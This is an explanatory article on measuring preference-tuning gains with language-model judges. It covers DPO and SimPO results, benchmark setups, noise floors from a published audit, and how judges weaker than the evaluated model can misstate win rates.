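# Weak judges and starting-checkpoint baselines in reported preference-tuning gains

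## How a preference-tuning gain is measured

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. A developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, has a person or another model mark the better answer in each pair, and adjusts the model to make answers like the better ones more probable. This mostly affects tone, format and helpfulness, which have no answer key. Researchers therefore tend to use a second language model as a judge and report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tuned model's answer to a competing answer.

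A win rate depends on the tuned model, the judge and the opponent. A *gain* in win rate also depends on the baseline score it is measured from. Researchers often choose between training methods on gaps of a few points, so it matters in practice how much of a published gain would remain with a different judge or baseline.

### From supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the training that follows a model's initial training on internet text into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model the question-and-answer format by having it imitate example answers. Preference tuning comes next. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check. Developers vary the order, and for the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026),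 a family of released models, preference tuning came last, to refine conversational behaviour.

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) followed the usual academic route with Meta's Llama-3-8B. They first fine-tuned the raw pretrained model on UltraChat-200k, an open dataset, to get the starting checkpoint, meaning the model before preference tuning. They then trained that checkpoint on UltraFeedback, a set of answer pairs in which a stronger model had picked the winners. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the starting checkpoint scored 6.2%. It scored 18.2% after tuning with DPO, a standard method, and 22.0% after tuning with SimPO, the method the paper proposed.

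DPO stands for direct preference optimization, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it as a shortcut. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score, and then trains the policy to raise that score. Both procedures usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. It assigns every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a strength $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that one answer beats another at

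$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference in strength counts. Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. The formula also runs backwards: a win rate $p$ corresponds to a lead of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is how a table of wins and losses between whole models becomes a ranking.

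RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that solves this problem is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round, so that the reward appears as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that needs no separate reward model. Let $s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for how much more probable, on a log scale, the policy $\pi_\theta$ makes an answer than the reference does. The loss is then

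$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The reference policy is normally a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. At the first step the two models are therefore identical, $s_\theta$ is zero for every answer, and the loss is $\log 2$ on every pair, however good or bad the checkpoint is. The loss then falls only as the policy shifts probability towards preferred answers by more than the reference does. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. In RLHF the same restraint keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

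SimPO drops the reference policy from the loss. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and uses a fixed target margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Training still starts from the same checkpoint, and the first row of the results table reports that checkpoint.

### Three benchmarks

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. The table gives the standard configuration, as Meng and colleagues used it.

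| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Opponent | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (1106 preview) | GPT-4 Turbo (1106 preview) | Pairwise win rate |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo (1106 preview) | GPT-4-0314 | Pairwise win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | None | 1 to 10 points per answer |

On AlpacaEval 2, the judge receives the policy's answer and the opponent's answer in random order and returns a probability that the policy's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over the 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added the length-controlled version that most papers now quote, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. In both versions, the opponent scores exactly 50% against itself.

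Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. They sorted the prompts into 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and sampled two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge writes its own solution to each prompt, then rates its preference between two answers on a five-point scale. It does this twice per prompt, with the order of the answers swapped, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position (position bias). The resulting 1,000 judgments are used to fit a Bradley–Terry model.

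MT-Bench usually has a judge grade each answer alone, without comparing it to another model's answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote its ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they warned that such grading may miss subtle differences between models and that scores may shift when the judge changes. In the Llama-3-8B experiment, DPO and SimPO both scored 7.7 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge, but scored 15.9% and 23.4% on Arena-Hard.

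All three benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024 and remain in use. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) reported AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores for a new variant of DPO. But papers that name the same benchmark may now use different judges or opponents. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the standard opponents but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge throughout, to save money. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports AlpacaEval 2 results with both the original judge and Llama-3.3 70B, and marks the second set with an asterisk. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) includes an "AlpacaEval-style" test on 805 instructions, with text-davinci-003, a much older OpenAI model, as the opponent.

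The choice of opponent matters more than most papers suggest. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that changing the opponent has an effect comparable to changing the judge, and often a larger one. Depending on the judge, the correlation between the resulting scores and human judgments differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst opponents.

### Two jobs for a judge, three kinds of baseline

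A preference-tuning experiment can use judges at two points. The training judge, which may be a reward model, a language model or a group of people, supplies the preferences from which the policy learns. The evaluation judge scores the finished policy. Some papers use different models for the two roles. *Less Data, Better Alignment*, for example, used Qwen3-8B to select the training data for a seven-billion-parameter policy, and GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 to evaluate it. Changing the training judge alone can change the result substantially. When Meng and colleagues replaced the reward model PairRM with a stronger one, ArmoRM, to label data for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, SimPO's length-controlled score rose from 44.7% to 53.7% under the same evaluation judge.

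"Baseline" is a looser word. It can mean the starting checkpoint, an external model such as GPT-4 Turbo, or the same checkpoint tuned by a competing method. Papers often use two of these senses in one table. The win rates in the Llama-3-8B experiment are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, so the baseline looks external. The *gain*, however, is a subtraction:

$$\text{gain} = W(\text{tuned policy, opponent}) - W(\text{starting checkpoint, opponent}).$$

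A preference-tuning gain is the tuned model's score minus the starting checkpoint's score, both measured using the external model. A low starting score can make a modest model look like a large success. SimPO added 15.8 points to the Llama-3-8B checkpoint that Meng, Xia and Chen had fine-tuned themselves, but the resulting 22.0% was still below the 26.0% that Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B scored before they tuned it further.

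Some evaluations also lack an external opponent. *SLIME* (2026) replaced Arena-Hard's newer default opponent, OpenAI's o3-mini, with the untuned Gemma3-4B-it because o3-mini proved too strong for the paper's four-billion-parameter models. A policy trained from Gemma3-4B-it is then compared only with its own starting checkpoint.

### A worked example: 51.1% to 72.4%

The best-known result in the SimPO paper concerns Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's nine-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. In September 2024 Meng, Xia and Chen had the model write up to five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, used ArmoRM to choose winners and losers, and trained the model on the pairs. This took about 50,000 examples and 16 hours of computing on H100 chips, according to their conference slides. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, and its raw win rate rose from 38.1%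 to 65.9%.

How large the gain is depends on which baseline the reader has in mind.

| SimPO model compared with | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (72.4%) | Arena-Hard (59.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | +21.3 points (from 51.1%) | +18.3 points (from 40.8%) |
| Same checkpoint tuned with DPO | +4.6 points (from 67.8%) | +0.2 points (from 58.9%) |
| A tie with the benchmark's opponent | +22.4 points (from 50%) | +9.1 points (from 50%) |

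Most of the headline gain comes from preference tuning on these data with this training judge, and DPO would have produced that part too. The gain specific to SimPO is 4.6 points on one benchmark and almost nothing on the other.

If the judge's preferences between these models fit a single scale of strength, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, scores of 51.1% and 72.4% against a common opponent imply that the tuned model would beat its own starting checkpoint on roughly 72% of prompts. For the Llama-3-8B checkpoint, which went from 6.2% to 22.0%, the same calculation gives roughly 81%. The smaller rise in points implies a more lopsided match because a one-point gain reflects a larger difference in strength near 0% or 100% than near 50%. These win rates are inferred from the Bradley–Terry model, not measured, although Dubois and colleagues similarly use a fitted logistic model to predict win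 rates between any two entries on the leaderboard.

Another judge might have measured a different gain. GPT-4 Turbo judged the policy's answers against its own. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, though their data were too limited to establish a bias. A constant bias of that kind would lower the scores of both the checkpoint and the tuned model. It would distort the gain if tuning also changed how closely the policy's answers resembled GPT-4's, and the two scores don't show whether it did.

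The baseline is uncertain too. Meng, Xia and Chen noted that the released instruct checkpoints they labelled "SFT" might already have been through full RLHF. If that holds for Gemma-2-9B-it, the 21.3 points measure the effect of further preference tuning on an already preference-tuned model.

A win rate also doesn't show what users would notice or what the model lost in tuning. The tuned Gemma model rose from 36th place to 25th on Chatbot Arena, which is independent evidence that it improved but shows less clearly by how much. Its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. When Llama-3-8B was tuned with SimPO and ArmoRM, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 26.0% to 53.7%, but its accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 78.5% to 57.4%.

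### What makes a judge weak

Here, a judge is weak if it is less accurate than the policy on the task it is judging. Its size and age are only clues, because the same model can judge poorly or fairly well depending on how it is prompted. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded simple mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was shown misled it. In a test on ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Prompting it to reason through the problem first cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3.

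A judge's accuracy also needs measuring separately for wins and losses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes sensitivity, the share of true wins that the judge marks as wins, from specificity, the share of true losses that it marks as losses. If the two add up to 1, the judge does no better than guessing; a perfect judge scores 2. Both figures varied a good deal across judges and datasets. When GPT-4o-mini judged Claude 4 Opus, a much stronger model, the uncorrected win rate was consistently higher than the win rate based on human labels.

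Many academic papers instead pair a small policy with a larger judge. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) is typical, with policies of seven to twelve billion parameters and GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent. The judge is less likely to be weak in this setup, but the mathematics test is a reason not to rule it out. The developer of the strongest available model has no stronger judge to use, and so has to rely on a model that may be less accurate than the policy, on people, or on tasks whose answers can be checked.

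## What published papers claim and disclose

The SimPO gains in the worked example come from one judge and one set of prompts per benchmark. A gain smaller than the variation between judges and between sets of prompts is little evidence of improvement. Anand (2026) measured this variation in *Ask Which, Not How Good* and compared it with the gains that published papers claim. Anand estimates that most of those gains are too small to distinguish from noise. The study covers any comparison of systems scored by a language model, not only preference tuning.

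### Disclosure in 227 papers

Anand collected 628 preprints from 2024 to 2026 using five search queries fixed in advance, drew 320 of them at random, and had a language model code each one. The model had to quote the passage that supported each answer or mark the item as not stated. Coding succeeded for 312 papers, and 227 of those used a judge to compare systems.

| What the paper states | Share | Papers out of 227 |
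|---|---|---|
| Name of the judge | 91.2% | 207 |
| Number of prompts | 70.0% | 159 |
| Any uncertainty (interval, standard deviation or test) | 45.8% | 104 |
| Version of the judge | 38.8% | 88 |
| Whether the evaluation had repeat runs | 19.8% | 45 |
| Control of the order of answers | 15.9% | 36 |

Anand's text gives the number of papers behind these rates as 227, but the original table's caption gives it as 92. The percentages support 227, because all six correspond to a whole number of papers out of 227 and none does out of 92.

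Some of these rates are more reliable than others. A person coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers and agreed with the model on 88% of items. They disagreed about repetition in only one paper, but they often disagreed about judge versions. The person found a fixed version in 73% of the 30 papers and the model in 53%, because the person accepted looser descriptions. The 38.8% figure for fixed judge versions is therefore rough. The 19.8% figure for repetition is probably too high, since it includes papers that called the judge twice only to swap the order of the answers.

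The 15.9% figure for order control probably understates how common good practice is. Some of the 227 papers score one answer at a time, so they have no order to control. A paper that ran AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard as supplied may also have controlled the order without mentioning it.

Repeating an evaluation can also mislead if the software returns stored answers. In Anand's own experiment, 99.8% of the repeat calls at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response. The judges would have looked perfectly consistent if Anand had not checked the response identifiers.

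### Why more prompts don't remove the noise

The usual remedy for a noisy benchmark is to add prompts. Anand's model shows why this works only up to a point. It treats each score as a sum of separate effects. When judge $j$ scores system $s$ on prompt $i$ for the $r$-th time, the score is

$$\text{score} = m + a_s + b_i + c_j + d_{si} + g_{sj} + h_{ij} + k_{sij} + \varepsilon_{sijr}.$$

A system here is a model with a particular prompt configuration. The constant $m$ is the overall average, and $a_s$ is the system's general quality, which the evaluation is meant to measure. The next two terms are how easy the prompt is and how lenient the judge is. Among the interactions, $d_{si}$ is a system's strength on one prompt, and $g_{sj}$ is one judge's bias toward one system, perhaps because of its style. The last term is the change in score when the same judge grades the same answer again. Each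 effect has a variance, written $\sigma^2$ with the matching subscript.

When two systems face the same prompts and judges, an easy prompt or a lenient judge helps both equally and drops out of the difference. Only the effects that involve the system remain. With $n_i$ prompts, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ repeats, the error variance of a system's average score is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_r}{n_j}\right),$$

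where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between repeats. If the errors of the two systems are independent, their difference has twice this variance. The minimum detectable difference at the usual 95% level, which Anand also calls the noise floor, is then $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$.

Adding prompts shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first, $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$, unchanged, because a judge that favours a system's style will favour it on every new prompt. Only adding judges can average out that preference. For MT-Bench with one judge, Anand's variances give a floor of 0.63 points on a 0–5 scale with 30 prompts, 0.54 with the benchmark's 80, and about 0.47 with an unlimited number.

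The same variances also give the reliability, $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\delta^2)$, which is the share of the variation in average scores that comes from real differences between systems. With one judge, reliability approaches $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2)$ as the number of prompts grows. Anand calls this limit the ceiling and takes 0.8 as the conventional standard for a usable measurement.

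Anand collected about 350,000 judgments to estimate the variances. Fourteen models, each in three prompt configurations, answered prompts from the three standard benchmarks and from a fourth set that Anand selected to distinguish between systems. Nine judges each scored every answer individually, three times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Source of prompts | Noise floor (30 prompts, one judge) | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed to reach 0.8 (from nine / from six) |
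|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Anand's selected prompts | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

The nine judges include an older model, a deliberately weak one, and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. Few researchers would choose that panel, so Anand treats the results from the six current models as the main ones. With those six, one judge can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets. The noise floors in the table come from all nine judges and are probably too high for a current panel.

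The scoring instructions also matter. Anand reran the MT-Bench prompts with the benchmark's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers. On matched data, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. The noise floor changed much less, from 0.61 to 0.56 on the common 0–5 scale.

### Claimed gains beside the noise floor

Anand recovered 157 headline gains from the 227 papers. Sixty were on point scales that convert to 0–5, with a median gain of 0.28. Another 53 were differences in win rate, with a median of 7.0 percentage points. Anand set aside the other 44 because converting their scales would have required guessing.

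Seventeen of the 60 point-scale gains were on MT-Bench, the only benchmark that appeared often enough for a like-for-like comparison. All 17 are below the floor for 80 prompts, which is 0.54 on the 0–5 scale, and the median gain is 0.17. On MT-Bench's own 1–10 scale, that floor is nearly a full point and the median gain is about 0.3. This result is unlikely to depend on Anand's generic scoring instructions, at least for the typical paper, because the variances measured with MT-Bench's own template imply a floor of about 0.47 on the 0–5 scale for 80 prompts, still well above the median gain.

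The other 43 gains mostly come from one-off tests whose noise nobody has measured. If the standard benchmarks' floors are applied to all 60 gains, between 60% and 73% fall below them. Anand regards that range as an upper bound.

A gain below the floor may still be real, because the method misses real differences between close competitors. For neighbouring systems in the top ten, a single judge put the pair in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Anand also compared pairs of independent samples from the same system, where the true difference is zero, and found a false difference in only 2.5% of cases.

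The floor is also demanding because it tests whether a gain would hold up with a different judge. The ordinary method of resampling the prompts gives a margin of 0.34 to 0.49 points, against floors of 0.58 to 1.24 when the judge may change too. The smaller margin is fair if a researcher claims only that one named judge, such as GPT-4 Turbo, prefers the tuned model, but it is too small to support a claim that the model got better.

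For preference tuning, the assumption of independent errors is doubtful. A tuned model and its starting checkpoint share most of what they learned, so a judge's bias towards one probably extends to the other. If their errors have a correlation of $c$, the floor is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it. But tuning may weaken the correlation by moving the model towards a style that some judges like and others don't. Anand did not estimate the correlation for such pairs, so the floors are only a rough guide to gains over a starting checkpoint.

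Anand's systems are finished models, and each repeat is a new judgment of the same answers, so the model's noise floor doesn't include variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different policy.

Among the 60 point-scale gains, 40% of those from papers that stated both the judge and the number of prompts exceeded the MT-Bench floor, compared with 24% of the rest. Anand's explanation is that papers that report a prompt count tend to have used more prompts. Across the full audit, 146 of the 227 papers (64.3%) stated both facts, the minimum needed to estimate a floor.

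### Pairwise judging

The main results above come from judges that score one answer at a time. Anand found that judges disagreed far less in the pairwise format of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Four judges compared answers from 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini's answers on 24 prompts, judging every pair twice in each order. After incomplete data were removed, 11 systems remained, and the ceiling for a single judge was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Leaving out the models from 2023 lowered the ceiling only to between 0.954 and 0.974, depending on the order of the answers. Anand concludes that the low ceilings come from one-at-a-time scoring, not from a general failing of language-model judges.

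This is strong evidence that one judge can rank systems whose quality differs widely. The win rates in this test ran from 10% to 87%. Small gains are another matter, because the noise floor depends on the absolute size of the disagreement. The variance of the system-by-judge effect was 0.0011, a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points. Even with unlimited prompts, one judge then has a floor of

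$$1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.0011} \approx 0.092,$$

or 9.2 points. Anand reports floors of 10.1 points for Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 9.8 for AlpacaEval 2's 805. Of the 53 published win-rate gains, 37 fall below the floor that applies to them. A second judge lowers the floors to 7.5 and 7.1 points, which leaves 27 gains below.

Anand attributes this to the modest number of prompts, but the variances suggest that going from 805 prompts to infinitely many would lower the floor only from 9.8 points to 9.2. Nearly all of the remaining floor comes from disagreement between judges, even though that disagreement is small compared with the differences between the systems. The 9.2-point figure is uncertain, because Anand's separate fits for each order of the answers, with and without the older models, imply floors between 5.1 and 12.6 points for unlimited prompts. At the low end of that range, the median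 claimed gain of 7.0 points would be detectable with enough prompts.

Taken at face value, these floors are well below the gain that the SimPO-tuned Gemma model made over its starting checkpoint, but above SimPO's lead over DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain was 21.3 points and the lead was 4.6, against a floor of 9.8. On Arena-Hard, the gain was 18.3 points and the lead was 0.2, against a floor of 10.1.

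Pairwise judging is also subject to position bias. The same system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first than when it came second, a difference larger than the median published gain. In a direct match between a tuned model and its starting checkpoint, always showing the tuned model's answer first would add about 4.3 points to its win rate over a balanced test.

Subtracting two win rates against a common opponent removes any bias that is equal for both. But the bias differed between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. If the biases of two systems vary independently by that much and both systems always appear first, the error left in the gain has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Some of the measured variation is noise, because the test had few prompts. Judging each pair in both orders avoids the problem but doubles the number of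 judge calls.

The pairwise results need replication more than the rest of the study. They come from only 11 systems and about 20 prompts. The floors are for raw win rates with Anand's own prompts, judges and opponent, but Anand applied them to papers that used other opponents and often reported length-controlled scores. The judgments and code are available only on request, which makes an independent check harder.

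Agreement between judges also doesn't guarantee that they are right. On SummEval, a set of summaries rated by experts, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### Four recent papers

Four papers from late 2025 and 2026 illustrate how much the set-ups behind reported gains vary, though they are not a representative sample. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* proposes HyPO, a variant of DPO that ignores the reference policy on pairs where the reference favours the rejected answer. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) proposes MMPO, an alternative to DPO.

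The other two use reinforcement learning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, train a model through a game in which five players do the same task and one, the spy, has incomplete information. The players vote on who the spy is, and answers that attract votes earn less reward. This is a borderline case of preference tuning, because the votes compare answers but nobody labels a winner in advance. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, train a policy to do well even if the training judge's preferences are somewhat wrong.

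| Paper | Policy | Training judge | Evaluation judge | Baseline | Result | Seeds or interval beside the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Mismatch* | Llama-3-8B | AI labels in UltraFeedback | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | Same checkpoint tuned with DPO | 34.7% against 24.3% on AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (+10.4 points) | None |
| Najafi and Fyshe | Llama-3-8B | AI labels in UltraFeedback, plus Orca pairs | GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged | Starting checkpoint, as opponent | 63.4% (+13.4 over a tie) | None |
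| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Votes of the players in the game | GPT-4o | Starting checkpoint, as opponent | 77.3% on creative writing (+27.3 over a tie) | None |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B | PairRM | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Gemma-4-31B and Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | Policy tuned with a rival method, as opponent | 49.2% to 73.2% (−0.8 to +23.2 over a tie) | None |

The figures in the results column can't be ranked against each other, because the first row is a difference between two scores against GPT-4 Turbo and the other three are direct matches against different opponents. Najafi and Fyshe warn that even their own win rates are not comparable across model sizes, because each model is compared with its own starting checkpoint.

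The HyPO paper still used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as its judge in 2026, so its numbers are comparable with SimPO's but subject to the same judge's preferences. Its headline result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across twelve comparisons (four policies with three scores each). In percentage points, the average gain is 8.9. The largest relative gain, 76%, is a rise from 7.9% to 13.9% on Arena-Hard. Six of the twelve gains over DPO exceed Anand's one-judge floors. The gains over SimPO range from 0.5 to 7.9 points, and none exceeds the floors. All twelve are positive, which is some evidence of improvement, although they share one judge and several of them share the same answers.

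Part of HyPO's gain over DPO also comes from two changes that have little to do with the paper's central idea. The full method replaced the usual reference policy with a checkpoint already tuned by SimPO and added a fixed margin to the loss. Without either change, HyPO scored 28.8% on Llama-3-8B, 4.5 points more than DPO.

When the baseline is a rival method, its settings affect the gain too. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SimPO to train the small model Pythia-2.8B on pairs of answers with similar rewards. In a GPT-4-based evaluation, the model's win rate was 3.2% with a target margin of 6 and 49.5% with a margin of 1. A new method would show a much larger gain if it were compared with the first result instead of the second.

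Choosing the best checkpoint after the evaluation can similarly inflate a result, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Najafi and Fyshe trained each model for five epochs at three settings of $\beta$ and reported the peak win rate for each method. At eight billion parameters, their own method, MMPO, scored 63.4% and DPO scored 64.5%, which is best read as a tie given the noise.

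Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each pair of answers in both orders, which corrects for average position bias. One of their tables may also contain an accidental measurement of noise. It lists win rates against the untrained Qwen3-4B on three summarisation benchmarks, including 52.8%, 51.2% and 54.8% for the untrained model itself. A model compared with itself should score about 50%, so if that row is such a comparison, errors of a few points are normal in this set-up. The trained model's average of 70.2% is far outside that range.

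The results from Ahmed and colleagues appear to conflict with Anand's finding that judges barely disagree in pairwise comparisons. One trained policy's win rate over the same rival was 70.8%, 57.7% or 49.2%, depending on the judge. Each figure is based on 1,000 prompts, so prompt sampling alone would account for only about 3 points either way. The findings probably differ because Anand's systems varied widely in quality and these two policies did not. When two policies are close in quality, the winner may depend mostly on the judge's preferences, and many preference-tuning papers compare close policies.

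Nothing about model size suggests that these four papers used weak judges. The policies in the table have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the judges are either commercial models or open models that are newer and mostly much larger than the policies. The share of all papers that use an evaluation judge weaker than the policy is unknown. Anand's audit recorded whether papers named the judge but did not compare the judge's accuracy with that of the systems it scored. Estimating the share would require both accuracies on the same task, and about 60% of the audited papers do not specify which version of the judge they used.

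## What a judge weaker than the model can establish

A weak judge can make a preference-tuning gain look smaller or larger than it is, depending on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Its overall accuracy isn't enough to determine the direction. A simple error model shows why, and why extra judgments can't replace a sample of reliably labeled answers.

### Random errors and errors that favour a style

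Suppose that one of the two answers to each prompt is truly better. Let $w$ be the true win rate, meaning the share of prompts on which the tuned model's answer is the better one. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge prefers the tuned answer when it is better, and $b$ the probability that the judge prefers it when it is worse. In the terms introduced earlier, $a$ is the judge's sensitivity and $b$ is one minus its specificity. The observed win rate is

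$$W = aw + b(1-w) = b + (a-b)\,w.$$

If a judge errs at random on 30% of prompts, so that $a=0.7$ and $b=0.3$, a true win rate of 55% is measured as 52%. The judge shrinks every lead to 40% of its real size, but the better model still comes out ahead if there are enough prompts. A tie is still measured as 50%, so these errors don't create a lead where there is none. Detecting the smaller lead takes about six times as many prompts ($1/0.4^2 = 6.25$).

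A judge that favors the style the model learned in tuning might have $a=0.85$ and $b=0.4$. If the two models were evenly matched, this judge would pick the better answer on 72.5% of prompts, slightly more often than the random judge, but it would give the tuned model a win rate of 62.5%. The tuned model would appear to win at any true win rate above about 22%.

As with position bias, subtracting the starting checkpoint's score cancels only the bias that both models share. Suppose the checkpoint's and the tuned model's answers are both exactly as good as those of the benchmark's opponent, but the judge makes random errors on the checkpoint's answers and style-driven errors on the tuned model's. The checkpoint scores 50% and the tuned model 62.5%, which a paper would report as a gain of 12.5 points.

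Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) illustrate both kinds of error with simulations in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They ranked models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using a simulated judge that gave the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. The ranking barely changed. When they instead used Llama-3-70B's answers as the key, the ranking of ten leading models was badly out of order, although Llama-3-70B answered 79% of the questions correctly.

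A weak judge's errors can be systematic because strong models tend to get the same questions right. If a judge marks yes-or-no questions by its own answers, and a group of better models get right everything the judge gets right, then those models differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. On those questions the judge marks every correct answer as a mistake, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order. Real models don't overlap so neatly, which is probably why Llama-3-70B scrambled the order without reversing it.

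### Why more judgments don't reveal the true win rate

A researcher who has only the judge's verdicts knows $W$ and has three unknowns. An observed win rate of 62.5% fits all of these cases:

| Chance the judge prefers the tuned answer when it is better ($a$) | Chance when it is worse ($b$) | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 62.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 81.3% |
| 0.85 | 0.40 | 50.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.475 | 40.0% |

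In the last row, the tuned model is worse than its opponent. Judging a million more prompts would measure $W$ very precisely but would not rule out any of the four rows. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit in its statistical model, which combines a small set of answers labelled by both people and a judge with a large set labelled by the judge alone. The likelihood of the large set depends on the three unknowns, $a$, $b$ and $w$, only through $b + (a-b)w$, so separating them requires the human labels or outside knowledge of the judge.

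A judge's rate of agreement with people, which papers often quote in its defense, constrains its bias only loosely. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with the truth on a share $r$ of cases can misestimate a model's score by as much as $1-r$ in either direction, except when the true score is very high or very low. GPT-4's 85% agreement with experts on MT-Bench therefore allows a bias of 15 points. In the worst case, two models would have to differ by more than 30 points for such a judge to be certain to rank them correctly, and ranking models a few points apart would require agreement above 99%. Real judges are probably less biased than their agreement rates allow, but the rate alone can't show how biased they are, and the bias can change from one evaluated model to the next.

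### How many human labels a judge can save

If some human labels are necessary, a judge might still reduce the number. The standard method, prediction-powered inference, uses the human labels to measure the judge's bias and then subtracts it. Let $\bar J_N$ be the judge's win rate on a large set of $N$ prompts, and let $\bar H_n$ and $\bar J_n$ be the human and judge win rates on $n$ further prompts that both have labelled. The estimate is

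$$\hat w = \bar J_N + (\bar H_n - \bar J_n).$$

A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts track the human labels poorly, so a useless judge does not make the estimate worse. With unlimited judge verdicts, the variance of this estimate is $1-\rho^2$ times the variance from human labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the true label. The estimate is then as precise as one from $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many human labels without the judge.

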